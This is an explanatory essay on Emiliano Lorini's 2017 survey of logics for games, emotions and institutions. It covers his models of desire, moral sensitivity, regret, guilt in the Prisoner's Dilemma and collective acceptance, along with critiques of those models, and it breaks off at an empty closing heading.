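# Emiliano Lorini's survey "Logics for Games, Emotions and Institutions"

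## The article and its model of how an agent decides

"Logics for Games, Emotions and Institutions" is a survey article by Emiliano Lorini, a logician and artificial intelligence researcher at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse. It covers how logic and game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose) can describe agents who have beliefs, desires and emotions, interact with one another and live under common rules. It appeared in October 2017 in College Publications' *Journal of Applied Logics*, also called the *IfCoLog Journal of Logics and their Applications* (volume 4, number 9, pages 3075–3113). Lorini calls it an informal overview, and it contains no theorems and hardly any formulas, leaving the mathematics to the papers it cites.

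The issue brings together journal versions of four chapters for the Handbook of Normative Multi-Agent Systems. A normative multi-agent system is a set of interacting agents, human or artificial, together with explicit norms that each agent can decide to follow or break. In their editorial, Gabriella Pigozzi and Leendert van der Torre write that such chapters survey their area and may also contain a more personal view. Lorini's contains a good deal of his own view. He is an author of only 13 of the 158 works in the reference list, but the article relies heavily on them. One contains the formal version of the decision model, and others supply the accounts of surprise, regret, moral guilt and the basis of institutions. So it is fair to read the article as a synthesis of Lorini's own research program as well as a survey of a field, which helps explain why the parts fit together so neatly.

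Lorini's motive for the survey is practical, since he expected people to deal every day with autonomous cars, robotic assistants for the elderly and robot companions for learning. He argues that such systems need a psychologically plausible model of the people around them to work out what those people need, predict what they will do and behave in a way they find believable. He builds his own model from the bottom up, starting with individual minds and their emotions, then moving to attitudes that groups hold collectively, and then to institutions, which he grounds in those attitudes. Finally, he returns to the individual to ask how an institution's norms affect her decisions.

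### Possible worlds

Nearly all the logics in the article represent an agent's state of mind as a set of possible worlds. A possible world is a way things might be, with every relevant question settled. An agent who is unsure about something cannot tell which of several worlds she is in, and the set contains those worlds. She believes that it is raining if it is raining in every world in the set. If it is raining in only some of them, she has no belief either way.

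A modal operator is a symbol that turns a sentence into a new sentence about, for example, what an agent believes or knows. If φ stands for "it is raining", then B<sub>i</sub>φ stands for "agent i believes that it is raining", and it is true exactly when φ is true at all the worlds that i considers possible. Knowledge and obligation have their own operators, each with its own set of worlds. Preference usually needs an ordering of worlds from worse to better.

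A well-known problem with this way of modelling belief is that an agent believes every logical consequence of her beliefs. If φ is true at all of her worlds and ψ follows logically from φ, then ψ is also true at all of them, so she believes ψ. She therefore believes even theorems nobody has thought of. No human does, so the model fits poorly with the project's stated aim of psychological plausibility.

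### Beliefs, desires and moral values

In Lorini's model, an agent's decisions start from beliefs, desires and moral values. Beliefs are meant to fit the world, so a belief that conflicts with the facts is wrong, whereas the world is meant to fit the agent's desires and moral values.

Beliefs come from perception, communication and inference. An agent may believe that there is a fire in the house because she sees it, because somebody told her, or because she sees smoke and knows what smoke means. Lorini treats trust as a belief too. A hearer accepts what a speaker tells her only if she believes that the speaker is a reliable source, one whose statements on the issue are true in normal conditions. She has to trust her own eyes in the same way. The pilot study *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025), which Lorini co-wrote, deals with a different kind of trust,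 the belief that another person is willing, competent and safe to deal with. It had language models assess this trust from dialogues between a professor and a prospective PhD student.

Lorini defines a desire as a mental picture of a pleasant state of affairs that moves the agent to bring it about. Someone who desires sushi enjoys imagining herself eating it, which motivates her to go to the restaurant. Following John Locke, Lorini adds that people desire only what they believe to be absent, and that they feel the lack as unease. Bodily needs activate many desires, as thirst activates the desire for water, but the designer of an artificial agent has to specify the trigger. In Lorini's example, a care robot's desire to give an old person her medicine becomes active every day at 4 pm. This example does not fit his definition very well, since nothing suggests that the robot finds the prospect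 pleasant. The desire still motivates the robot, but without the pleasure that was supposed to explain the motivation.

An agent with a moral value thinks that some state of affairs ought to be promoted because it is good in itself, whether or not it would bring her pleasure. Some moral values, such as fairness, may be innate products of evolution. Others begin as norms of the agent's group that she comes to hold as her own.

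### How much morality weighs

Desires and moral values together produce preferences. Lorini contrasts a purely hedonistic agent, who maximizes the satisfaction of her desires, with a purely moral agent, who maximizes the fulfillment of her moral values. All other agents fall between these extremes, and Lorini calls an agent's position between them her degree of moral sensitivity. This degree is a character trait with genetic or cultural origins in people and a setting in robots.

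The survey explains this in words only. The formal version is in Lorini's "A logic for reasoning about moral agents" (2016), whose main results he presented at a conference in Caen the following year. The slides, Lorini (2017), in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents*, give the rule through its consequences. Let m be the agent's moral sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to max. At m = 0 her preferences follow her desires, and at m = max they follow her moral values. For the cases in between, suppose that she desires φ to degree k and ψ to degree g. Then she prefers φ to ψ if

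(max − m) × k > m × h + (max − m) × g, for every degree h on the scale.

The left side scores φ as if it had no moral worth whatever. The right side scores ψ with moral worth h, and because the inequality must hold for every h, it must hold when ψ is morally perfect. So the condition describes a desire strong enough to win however the moral question comes out. A mirror-image condition covers moral values strong enough to win whatever the agent desires. Both conditions are what one would expect if utility, the number that measures how much an agent prefers something, is a weighted sum:

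utility = (max − m) × desire + m × value.

This formula is a reconstruction from the inequalities. Other functions could satisfy them too, but the weighted sum is the simplest.

Lorini's standard case of desire against morality is Adam and Eve, who want the forbidden fruit and have a moral obligation to leave it alone. Some invented numbers show how the formula treats them. On a scale from 0 to 10, let eating the fruit have desire 8 and value 0, and let abstaining have desire 1 and value 9. Then

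utility of eating = (10 − m) × 8 = 80 − 8m

utility of abstaining = (10 − m) × 1 + 9m = 10 + 8m.

The two are equal when 16m = 70, or m = 4.375. Eve eats if her sensitivity is 4 (48 against 42) and abstains if it is 5 (50 against 40).

Applying the inequalities from the slides to the same numbers shows that Eve's desires alone determine her choice when m is below roughly 4.1, and her values alone determine it when m is above roughly 5.3. Predicting her choice requires both sets of scores only when m is between these thresholds.

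The weighted sum does less well with the survey's other kind of dilemma, a conflict between two moral values. A soldier feels obliged to kill enemies because there is no other way to defend his country, but as a Catholic he also feels obliged not to kill. If both options have the same moral value, the value terms cancel, and he chooses the option he desires more unless his sensitivity is at the maximum. That may be a sensible way to break a tie, but it makes even a nearly perfect moral agent decide whether to kill based on his desires. The calculation also does not represent the fact that he violates a value either way.

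Lorini traces this "dual view" of morality to the economist John Harsanyi, for whom desires and moral values are two separate inputs to preference. He contrasts it with the view of another economist, Amartya Sen, for whom a moral value is a ranking of whole preference orderings. Suppose Eve prefers eating the fruit to abstaining. On Sen's view, she can still rank the ordering in which abstaining comes first above her own, which means she wishes she preferred to abstain. On Harsanyi's view, she has a single ordering that already includes her moral values, and she has no second standpoint from which to disapprove of it. But Sen's ranking does not by itself determine what Eve will do, because the model must also specify whether she acts on the preferences she has or on those she would like to have. A designer who needs a robot to choose therefore has an obvious reason to adopt Harsanyi's view,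 as Lorini does, though this is a reason of convenience and does not show that people's moral thinking works that way.

### Goals, and Mary's camera

In Lorini's model, an agent has φ as a goal if she prefers φ to be true rather than false, other things being equal, and considers φ possible. The second condition excludes preferences for things she is sure she cannot get.

Not every goal moves an agent to act, and the survey sets a stricter condition for those that do. A goal φ is motivating if the agent prefers every situation she can envisage where φ is true to every one she can envisage where φ is false, so she cannot be satisfied without φ.

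The example is a shopping trip. Mary wants a Nikon reflex camera, and she wants to spend no more than 300 euros. In the shop she finds that every such camera costs more. She can still imagine four situations, which she ranks as follows.

| Mary's ranking | Buys a Nikon | Spends | Believes it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | no | more than 300 euros | yes |
| Third | yes | more than 300 euros | yes |
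| Second | no | at most 300 euros | yes |
| Best | yes | at most 300 euros | no |

All four make up what Lorini calls her information set. The three that she believes possible are her belief set.

Having the Nikon is one of Mary's goals. For any fixed level of spending, whether more or less than 300 euros, she prefers having the camera, and she believes she can get one if she pays enough. Keeping to her 300-euro limit is also a goal, because she prefers to spend less with or without a camera and believes that she can. The two goals conflict in the shop, but each is achievable separately, and the definition does not require them to be achievable together.

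Only the spending limit is motivating. Mary prefers both situations in which she keeps to it over both in which she exceeds it. She would rather go home without a camera than spend more than 300 euros on the Nikon, so she buys nothing.

The example works, but the definition of a motivating goal is stricter than it looks. Suppose an agent had two motivating goals, φ and ψ, and could envisage one situation with φ but not ψ and another with ψ but not φ. She would have to prefer the first to the second because of φ, and the second to the first because of ψ, which is a contradiction. So an agent can have two motivating goals only if, in the situations she envisages, at least one of them is never achieved without the other. If someone wants to finish her thesis and also to look after her father, and can imagine managing either without the other, at most one of these goals is motivating. A goal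 that is not motivating can still determine what an agent does. If the shop cut its prices to 250 euros, Mary would buy the Nikon because she wants a Nikon.

### From decision to action

An agent's choice depends on her beliefs, her preferences and a criterion of rationality. Lorini lists several criteria without choosing among them. An agent may maximize expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks they are. If she has no probabilities, she may choose the action whose worst possible outcome is best (maxmin) or the one whose best possible outcome is best (maxmax). She may also satisfice, or settle for something good enough. Different criteria can lead to different actions from the same beliefs and preferences, so we can't use the architecture to predict what a particular agent will do without specifying her criterion.

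A decision produces an intention. A present-directed intention is a direct motivation to do something now, while a future-directed intention is part of a plan. For example, a traveler in Paris who has to be at the European Commission in Brussels at 2 pm intends to go to the station in two hours and then take the 10 am train. When the time comes, she acts unless she has reconsidered. Her action changes the environment, and she revises her beliefs when she perceives the change.

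### What the 2021 logics changed

In *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, Lorini (2021) rebuilt part of this model as an axiomatic system and proved that every formula true in all the models can be derived from the axioms. Each agent now has two orderings of the worlds in her information set, one by plausibility and one by desirability. She believes whatever is true at all the most plausible worlds. The orderings are independent, which rules out wishful thinking. Lorini says he is describing ideal agents free of cognitive bias, so the system falls some way short of the psychologically plausible model he called for in the survey.

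The survey gives desire a new and rather weak definition. An agent desires φ if φ is false at all the worlds she finds least desirable. Mary's least desirable world is the one where she has spent her money and has no Nikon, so she desires the camera and she desires to keep to her limit. Lorini points out a strange consequence of this definition, which is that whoever desires φ also desires φ together with anything else. If Mary desires a Nikon, she also desires a Nikon that breaks on the way home, because no world where she has a Nikon, broken or not, is among her least desirable. Strong desire avoids this by requiring every φ-world to be more desirable than every world without φ, which is the survey's condition for a motivating goal in a new setting. Mary strongly desires only to keep to her limit.

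Preference has an optimistic and a pessimistic form. An optimist compares the best situations in which φ is true with the best in which it is false, and a pessimist compares the worst situations of each kind. Preference is "realistic" if the agent considers only her most plausible worlds. For Mary, these are the three worlds she believes possible. If she is optimistic, she realistically prefers not to buy the Nikon, because the best she can expect without it is to keep her money. If she is pessimistic, she realistically prefers to buy it, because the worst that can happen without it is that she spends the money anyway and has no Nikon.

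The pessimist's answer reveals a gap in the theory. Lorini counts an agent as rational if the action she chooses is realistically at least as good as not choosing it. If buying the Nikon, making some other expensive purchase and buying nothing are three separate actions, a pessimistic Mary who buys the Nikon is rational by this definition, because "not buying the Nikon" includes wasting the money on something else. Yet buying nothing is plainly better for her. Lorini states that a rational agent's action is at least as good as each alternative, proves this for optimists and says the proof for pessimists is analogous. But the proof does not carry over to pessimists with three actions, and Mary is a counterexample. The result does hold with only two actions, as in the paper's example of two vehicles that meet at a crossroad and can each stop or continue.

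The crossroad also illustrates the main addition, a formal account of how desires change. One vehicle learns that the other is an ambulance with a patient on board. It then performs what Lorini calls a radical desire revision. This ranks every world in which the ambulance loses no time above every world in which it does, and keeps the old order within each group. A conservative revision moves only the least desirable worlds in which the ambulance loses time to the bottom of the ordering and leaves the rest unchanged. In the survey, emotions could change desires, but there was no rule for what the new desires would be.

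The logic has no ordering for moral values, so the vehicle's concern for the patient has to count as a desire. In *A Logic of Evaluation*, published the same year (2021), Lorini sets aside desire-based goals and computes preferences from values alone, without using numbers. One world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every value that the other satisfies. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that people construct their preferences from their values, and that a preference ordering leaves out much of what those values contain.

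This handles the soldier's case better than the weighted sum did. Defending his country satisfies one of his values and sparing the enemy satisfies another. Neither set of satisfied values contains the other, so the two options are incomparable, and Lorini's logic allows him to choose either without ranking one above the other. However, it also makes a great many other options incomparable. A world that satisfies nine of an agent's ten values is not better than a world that satisfies only the tenth. One of the 2021 logics also leaves out moral values and the other leaves out desires, so neither contains anything like moral sensitivity. Eve wanted one thing and valued another, and representing that conflict still requires the 2016 logic.

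## Emotions and beliefs in strategic choice

In Lorini's model, emotions arise from attitudes the agent already has. In psychology, an appraisal is the evaluation that triggers an emotion. Lorini builds four basic emotions from a goal and a belief about whether the agent will achieve it.

| | Believes the goal is met | Believes the goal is not met |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | joy | sadness |
| Uncertain | hope | fear |

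Taken literally, Lorini's definitions of sadness and goals imply that nobody can ever be sad. Sadness requires an agent to be certain that her goal φ is false, but φ can be her goal only if she considers it possible. The obvious repair is to define sadness in terms of what she would like, whether or not she thinks she can have it.

In *A logic of emotions*, Dastani and Lorini (2012) avoid the problem by giving each fact a degree of desirability that stays the same whatever the agent believes, and each belief a degree of strength. Every world has a number, from 0 up to some maximum, for how exceptional the agent finds it, and she believes whatever is true in all the worlds numbered 0. The strength of a belief is the number of the least exceptional world in which it is false. If the least exceptional world in which a robot's delivery fails is numbered 6, the robot believes with strength 6 that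 the delivery will succeed.

An agent hopes that an action will have some result if she intends the action, wants the result, and believes, without being certain, that the action will produce it. Fear is the same except that she wants to avoid the result. If she is certain of the result, she feels joy instead of hope, or distress instead of fear. Distress becomes sadness if she is also certain that nothing she can do would prevent the result.

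The intensity of a hope or fear rises with the strength of both the belief and the goal. Dastani and Lorini leave the formula open, suggesting an average or a product, but the choice matters. If an agent has, on a scale from 0 to 10, belief strength 9 and goal strength 1 for one result, and 5 and 5 for another, the averages are both 5, but the products are 9 and 25. The product seems more realistic, since few people get excited about something they barely want just because it is almost sure to happen.

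Either way, the definition leaves out a very common kind of hope, in which a person hopes for something she doesn't believe will happen. The survey's own example is someone who hopes to win the lottery. The 2012 definition requires her to believe with a strength of at least 1 that she will win, but people who buy lottery tickets don't normally believe that. The same problem arises for a passenger who fears turbulence on a flight she expects to be smooth.

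### Coping

An agent copes with an emotion by changing the world or her own attitudes. Someone who feels guilty about harming a friend can repair the damage or persuade herself that she wasn't responsible.

In Dastani and Lorini's logic, an agent may start coping when her fear or distress reaches a threshold, which is lower for more sensitive agents. If she believes that another action would prevent the bad result, she can drop her intention. Without that belief, she can weaken her belief that the result will follow, which is wishful thinking, or come to see the result as less bad.

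In one example, a robot intends to move a heavy container, which takes a full battery. It discovers that its battery is only half full, becomes certain that it will fail, and is distressed. Half a charge is enough to move a lighter container, so the robot believes it can still prevent the failure and may give up its original plan.

If there had been no lighter container, the robot could have turned to wishful thinking. Distress requires certainty, so weakening the belief turns distress into fear, provided the robot can imagine the plan succeeding. If the fear is still above the threshold, the robot can weaken the belief again. Lorini's 2021 logic for ideal agents rules out wishful thinking, whereas here it is a standard response to bad news the agent can't do anything about. This is truer to human psychology, but strange to want in a robot.

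Emotions can also affect a decision before the agent has felt them. In one of Lorini's examples, Peter, a researcher in Paris, accepts a professorship in the United States because he thinks he would probably regret refusing it. To model Peter, a logic has to represent what would have happened if he had chosen differently.

### Regret

In the 1990s, philosophers developed a suitable logic called STIT, for "seeing to it that". Each agent's choice rules out some possible outcomes, and everybody's choices together leave exactly one. The formula [J]χ means that the group J sees to it that χ. In other words, given its members' choices, χ is true whatever the other agents do.

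Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2009), in *A logic for reasoning about counterfactual emotions*, use this to define what an agent could have prevented. If χ is true, but the choices of everyone except i did not guarantee it, then i could have prevented it:

CHP<sub>i</sub>χ = χ ∧ ¬[everyone except i]χ.

Here ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". An agent regrets χ if she wanted χ to be false and knows that she could have prevented it:

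REGRET<sub>i</sub>χ = DES<sub>i</sub>¬χ ∧ K<sub>i</sub>CHP<sub>i</sub>χ.

In their small game, two people, here called Alice and Bob, look after a plant. Each can water it or do nothing. The plant lives if exactly one of them waters it, and dies if it gets no water or too much. Suppose neither waters it. Given what Bob did, Alice could have saved the plant by watering it. If she wanted it to live and knows all this, she regrets its death. The same is true of Bob. With the same wishes and knowledge, they would also regret its death if both had watered it.

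Suppose instead that the plant is so large that it needs water from both of them. Neither can save it alone, so if neither waters it, neither regrets its death by this definition. The logic can express that they could have saved it together, but the formula for regret refers only to what one agent could have done.

The definition of regret also ignores what an agent could have foreseen. A player who loses at rock-paper-scissors always knows afterwards which move would have won, so by this definition she regrets every defeat, although she could not have predicted her opponent's move. People may well feel this way, but it makes regret a poor guide to whether she chose badly.

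The treatment of desire is also quite crude. An agent desires χ if she knows that χ is true in every possible outcome marked as good for her. If no outcome is good, every χ and its negation trivially pass this test. Rejoicing is defined like regret, except that the agent desired χ. So an agent who knows that no outcome is good for her both regrets and rejoices at anything she knows she could have prevented.

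The formula has to treat "everyone except i" as a group, but Herzig and Schwarzentruber proved in 2008 that STIT with groups is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether some situation makes it true. Lorini and Schwarzentruber therefore use a fragment of the language in which "sees to it that" applies only to plain facts. They can write that Alice sees to it that the plant dies, but not that Alice sees to it that Bob sees to it that the plant dies.

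This is enough to express regret, and it makes the problem decidable. Without knowledge operators, checking whether a formula can be true is NP-complete, as in ordinary propositional logic. With the knowledge operators that regret requires, it is PSPACE-complete for two or more agents, which computer scientists think is harder. In the longer 2011 journal version, Lorini and Schwarzentruber also showed that the fragment is finitely axiomatizable, meaning that a finite list of axioms and rules can derive all its valid formulas.

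### Guilt and reproach

Regret requires only a frustrated desire. An agent feels moral guilt when she believes she is responsible for violating a moral value, and reproach when she believes somebody else is. *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (Lorini, Longin and Mayor, 2014) extends STIT to guilt, pride, moral approval and moral disapproval, and to collective responsibility and collective guilt. These two collective notions seem the right ones for the large plant.

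"Logics for Games, Emotions and Institutions" distinguishes what an agent knows before she chooses, after she has chosen but before she learns what the others chose, and after all the choices are public. The distinction matters for guilt. If Alice leaves the small plant dry, she doesn't know whether she has anything to feel guilty about until she learns whether Bob watered it.

In economists' models, guilt is usually what people feel when they hurt a partner or fail to meet the partner's expectations. Suppose a man lends his brother money, expecting never to get it back, and the brother keeps it. The brother has not disappointed any expectation, so he feels no guilt in a model based on expectations. But he still feels moral guilt if he thinks keeping the money is wrong.

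### Guilt in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Lorini also gives moral guilt a numerical form, in his slides from Caen. Each outcome of a game has an ideality, which measures how well it satisfies a norm. A player's guilt is

k × (best ideality she could have secured, given the others' moves − actual ideality),

where k is her sensitivity to the norm. She subtracts this guilt from her payoff. The sensitivity k plays a role similar to that of moral sensitivity in the earlier model, although it has no upper limit.

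Lorini takes his norm from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are fair only if they benefit the worst off. The ideality of an outcome is the lowest payoff any player receives.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In this example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Without guilt, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two rational players end up with 1 each. With guilt, a player's payoffs are as follows.

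| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | −k |
| She defects | 5 − 3k | 1 |

If a player defects against a cooperator, the lowest payoff is 0 when it could have been 3, so she loses 3k. Cooperating is at least as good for her when 3 ≥ 5 − 3k, or k ≥ 2/3. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing her own choice. Mutual defection is an equilibrium for every k, because a player facing a defector gets 1 if she defects and only −k if she cooperates.

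The −k in the table is odd because it means that a player who cooperates and is cheated feels guilty. She could have raised the lowest payoff, which is her own, from 0 to 1 by defecting, so her failure to protect herself violates the norm. Two defectors feel no guilt, since neither could have raised the lowest payoff alone. They are in the same position as Alice and Bob with the large plant.

### What the players have to believe

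With two equilibria, a player's choice depends on what she expects. Let p be the probability she gives to the other player cooperating. If k is at least 2/3, the table implies that she does better by cooperating when

p > (1 + k) / (4k − 1).

At k = 1 she cooperates only if she thinks the probability that the other player will cooperate is above 2/3. At k = 2 the threshold is 3/7, and it stays above 1/4 however large k becomes. So even an extremely guilt-prone player defects if she is pessimistic enough. This is partly due to the victim's strange guilt, without which the threshold at k = 1 would be 1/2.

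This is why game theorists need to ask about beliefs as well as payoffs. Epistemic game theory studies what players must believe about one another for us to expect a particular outcome. If neither player feels guilt, we can expect both to defect as long as each is rational, because defecting is better whatever the other does. If one player feels no guilt (k = 0) and the other does (k = 1), the second player's choice depends on what she believes about the first. If she knows his payoffs and believes he is rational, she expects him to defect, so she defects too.

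In more complicated games, this reasoning can take many steps. Common belief in rationality means that everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. It justifies repeatedly deleting any action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. But if both players have k = 1, there is nothing to delete, and even common belief in rationality is compatible with any outcome. To guarantee an equilibrium, theorists usually assume that each player knows what the others will choose, which is a strong assumption when the players choose at the same time.

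Lorini is particularly interested in logics that do this without probabilities. They rank worlds by plausibility instead, as his 2021 logic for ideal agents does. The arguments about dominated actions still hold, because they don't depend on how likely anything is, but the threshold of 2/3 no longer applies. If a player with k = 1 finds cooperation and defection by the other player equally plausible, she defects under the cautious maxmin rule, since 1 is better than −1, and cooperates under the hopeful maxmax rule, since 3 is better than 2. Probabilistic logics avoid the need for such a rule, but someone has to specify the probabilities.

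### Does guilt pay?

In a single game, a player who feels guilt passes up the chance to earn 5. Whether she does better in the long run depends on how often she plays and whom she meets. Lorini and Mühlenbernd (2018) studied this in two stages, extending work they presented in 2015. In the first stage, agents with different sensitivities to the Rawlsian norm play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and learn by "fictitious play", in which each agent assumes that her opponent will cooperate as often as he has in the past and chooses her best response. In the second stage, the repeated game is treated as a single larger game, and a population evolves in which more successful types become more common.

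They found that high sensitivity to the norm is beneficial in the long term, when agents have time to settle into mutual cooperation. They also found that cooperation and this sensitivity can evolve together in a population that starts with only defectors.

A simplified calculation with the payoffs above shows why time matters. Suppose sensitive agents (k = 1) start by cooperating and then learn by fictitious play, while other agents always defect. Over ten rounds, two sensitive agents earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When a sensitive agent meets a defector, she loses the first round and defects from then on, so she earns 9 and he earns 14. With random pairing, sensitive agents do better on average than defectors once they make up more than 1/17 of the population, but they never do better if the game lasts only two rounds.

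The choice of norm matters just as much. *Moral Guilt* (Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor, 2013) used an earlier simulation to compare the Rawlsian norm with one based on Harsanyi, which defines the ideality of an outcome as the sum of everybody's payoffs. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. There was one agent for each level of guilt aversion from 0 to 10, in increments of 0.1. Each of the 20 runs paired the agents at random for 5,000 steps.

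Agents with more guilt aversion earned more on average under the Rawlsian norm but less under Harsanyi's. Cooperating increases the total payoff even when the other player defects, so under Harsanyi's norm any agent with guilt aversion above 1 always cooperates, and defectors exploit her indefinitely. The Rawlsian norm allows her to stop cooperating with players who have defected against her.

Gaudou and colleagues report that the results did not vary between runs, even though first moves were random. This is surprising because, under the learning rule they describe, two agents who both defect in their first meeting expect defection from then on, and so should defect forever, however guilt-prone they are. Some pairs should therefore cooperate in one run and not in another.

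These simulations are useful for working out what the assumptions imply, but they are weak evidence about how human morality evolved. They cover one game, one kind of learning and two norms, and changing the norm was enough to reverse the result. In the 2013 model, agents also learn about each partner separately, so an agent cheated by a hundred partners is no more suspicious of the next one.

Simulations also don't show whether real people feel this kind of guilt. Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, ran a laboratory test of two explanations for trustworthy behavior, guilt aversion and inequity aversion (a dislike of unequal payoffs). When he doubled the amount that the trusting player started with, cooperative behavior fell by roughly half, as inequity aversion predicted. This is evidence against the economists' kind of guilt, but it gives little support to Lorini's. The effect came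 mostly from the trusted player's dislike of ending up with less than the other player, whereas a Rawlsian agent is supposed to care about whoever is worst off.

### Excuses and rational capability

Guilt and regret concern past choices, but an agent who can anticipate them can use them to choose better. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) develop this idea for agents with several values. Their basic notion, passive responsibility, is the "could have prevented" condition from the definition of regret.

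They add that an agent may have an excuse. Suppose that Alice and Bob have both left the small plant dry, and somebody tells Alice that she should have watered it. She can answer that if Bob had watered it, her watering would have killed it. In general, an agent has an excuse if the others could have acted in a way that would have made her choice better than the one her accuser recommends.

Parker and colleagues prove that each kind of responsibility corresponds to a familiar rule of choice. An agent minimizes the worst passive responsibility she might bear by minimizing her worst possible regret. She minimizes responsibility for which she has no excuse by avoiding dominated strategies, meaning those for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better.

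Their agents compare outcomes by counting how many of their most important values each outcome satisfies, and look at less important values only to break ties. This lets them compare any two outcomes, which Lorini's 2021 logic of values did not allow. However, Alice has her excuse even if Bob has never watered a plant, because the agents know nothing about what the others want and so treat every action available to the others as possible.

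*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (2025), which Lorini co-wrote, focuses more on computation. It uses LTLf, a logic for describing what happens over a finite sequence of steps. The paper links responsibility to methods for automatically constructing strategies, and gives algorithms for determining what an agent is responsible for, both in advance and afterwards.

Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025), in *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games*, ask what a group can achieve if its members act rationally. Standard logics such as ATL describe what groups of agents can bring about over time, but not what the agents want. Li and colleagues add each agent's preferences over possible futures, and count a strategy as rational unless the agent has another that is better whatever the other agents do. If preferences are stable over time, formulas of the new logic translate efficiently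 into ATL, so checking whether they can be true is no harder than in ATL. Their algorithm for checking whether a formula holds in a particular system works only when agents have short-sighted preferences.

This is a very weak standard of rationality. In their example, two vehicles meet at a crossing, and each wants to cross but above all to avoid a collision. Moving immediately counts as rational for both, because each would get across if the other waited, so two rational vehicles can crash. In the guilt-adjusted Prisoner's Dilemma, the same standard requires players to defect if k is below 2/3. For higher k, it permits either choice, and a player's choice depends on how likely she thinks the other is to cooperate.

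## How shared attitudes sustain institutions

In Lorini's view, an institution and its norms exist only as long as its members have the right collective attitudes, and they change when those attitudes change. He therefore asks what people are describing when they say that a family prefers something, a company has a goal or scientists hold a view, since a group has no mind. He criticizes earlier models of artificial institutions for leaving out this dependence on collective attitudes. In some of them, agents can break the rules, but nothing explains where the rules came from or how the members could replace them.

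Following the philosopher Christian List, Lorini distinguishes aggregate attitudes from common ones. An aggregate attitude summarizes the attitudes of individual members with a statistic or a voting rule. If most jurors judge the defendant guilty, so does the jury. Nobody has to be aware of an aggregate attitude. For example, two people can both believe that a shop is closed without knowing that they agree. A common attitude is one that every member holds, and they are all aware that they all hold it.

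### Common belief

A group has a common belief that φ if everyone in it believes φ, everyone believes that everyone believes φ, and so on without end. In a possible-worlds model, this means that φ is true in every world that at least one member considers possible, in every world that at least one member considers possible in those worlds, and so on.

Lorini has a good example of why the higher levels matter. Two theaters perform *Don Giovanni* and *The Barber of Seville* on the same evening. Mike sees *Don Giovanni*, and the next morning he asks Mary whether she enjoyed the opera. Suppose Mary saw *Don Giovanni* too, and each believes the other did, but Mary thinks Mike believes she went to *The Barber*. She will then think he is asking about *The Barber*, so they misunderstand each other even though both are right about what the other saw.

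A public announcement can create common belief if everyone hears it, everyone perceives that everyone hears it, and so on. In another of Lorini's examples, a red light warns two robots of danger. If both face the light but neither can see the other, each believes there is danger but doesn't know whether the other does. If one can also see that the other is facing the light, it believes that the other believes there is danger. To form a common belief, they must both see the light and see each other seeing it. They must also trust the light, and presumably each must believe that the other trusts it.

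Herzig and Lorini (2009) prove a result about joint attacks in their lecture slides *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*. Suppose that each agent joins an attack exactly when she believes that all of them will, and that the agents have a common belief that they each follow this rule. Then they all attack if and only if it is common belief that they all attack.

Lorini and Éloan Rapion returned to collective attitudes in 2022, using belief bases. A belief base is the set of formulas an agent explicitly believes, and her implicit beliefs are whatever follows from it. Agents in possible-worlds models believe every consequence of their beliefs. Belief bases help with this problem because an agent need not explicitly believe what follows from her base. They also offer a natural way to model pooled belief. If one detective believes that the murderer is tall and another that the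 murderer is young, neither believes that the murderer is both tall and young, but this follows from their combined bases.

### Accepting something as a member

A group can accept something that is not a common belief among its members. Suppose a parliament decides by majority vote that a military action against another country is legitimate. As members of parliament, all the deputies accept that it is, including those who voted against it and still believe the opposite. Their view is not a common belief, because that would require every deputy to believe it. In a more extreme case, which Herzig and Lorini take from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, the Communist Party of Ruritania accepts that capitalist countries will soon perish, although none of its members believes it.

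Lorini calls this attitude collective acceptance. Unlike common belief, it requires the agents to identify themselves and recognize one another as members of the same institution. Two strangers, for example, can have a common belief that 2 + 2 = 4 without forming a group in any interesting sense.

Lorini, Longin and colleagues (2009), in *The logic of acceptance*, turned the idea into a modal logic. The formula

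A<sub>C:x</sub>φ

means that the agents in the set C accept φ when they function together as members of institution x. For example, activists accept, as members of Greenpeace, that their mission is to protect the Earth. Each set of agents has its own set of possible worlds for each institution, and the agents accept whatever is true in all of those worlds. If there are no such worlds, they trivially accept everything, including a contradiction, written ⊥. This is how the logic represents agents who are not functioning as members of x at all. Genuine acceptance therefore requires both A<sub>C:x</sub>φ and ¬A<sub>C:x</sub>⊥.

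Hakli and Negri (2011) restate the axioms in *Reasoning about collectively accepted group beliefs*. In the table, D is any non-empty part of C, and y is any institution.

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A<sub>C:x</sub>φ → A<sub>D:y</sub>A<sub>C:x</sub>φ | Part of a group accepts, in any institution, that the whole group accepts φ in x |
| ¬A<sub>C:x</sub>φ → A<sub>D:y</sub>¬A<sub>C:x</sub>φ | The same holds for what the group does not accept |
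| (¬A<sub>C:x</sub>⊥ ∧ A<sub>C:x</sub>φ) → A<sub>D:x</sub>φ | Whatever a functioning group accepts, every part of it accepts |
| A<sub>C:x</sub>(all members of C accept φ in x → φ) | The group accepts that φ is true if all its members accept φ |
| ¬A<sub>C:x</sub>⊥ → ¬A<sub>D:x</sub>⊥ | If a group functions in x, so does every part of it |

The first axiom implies that French Catholics who accept the president's supreme authority as French citizens also accept, as Catholics, that they accept it as citizens. Herzig and Lorini leave out the last axiom because eleven players can be a football team even though ten of those players on their own are not one.

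### From acceptance to law

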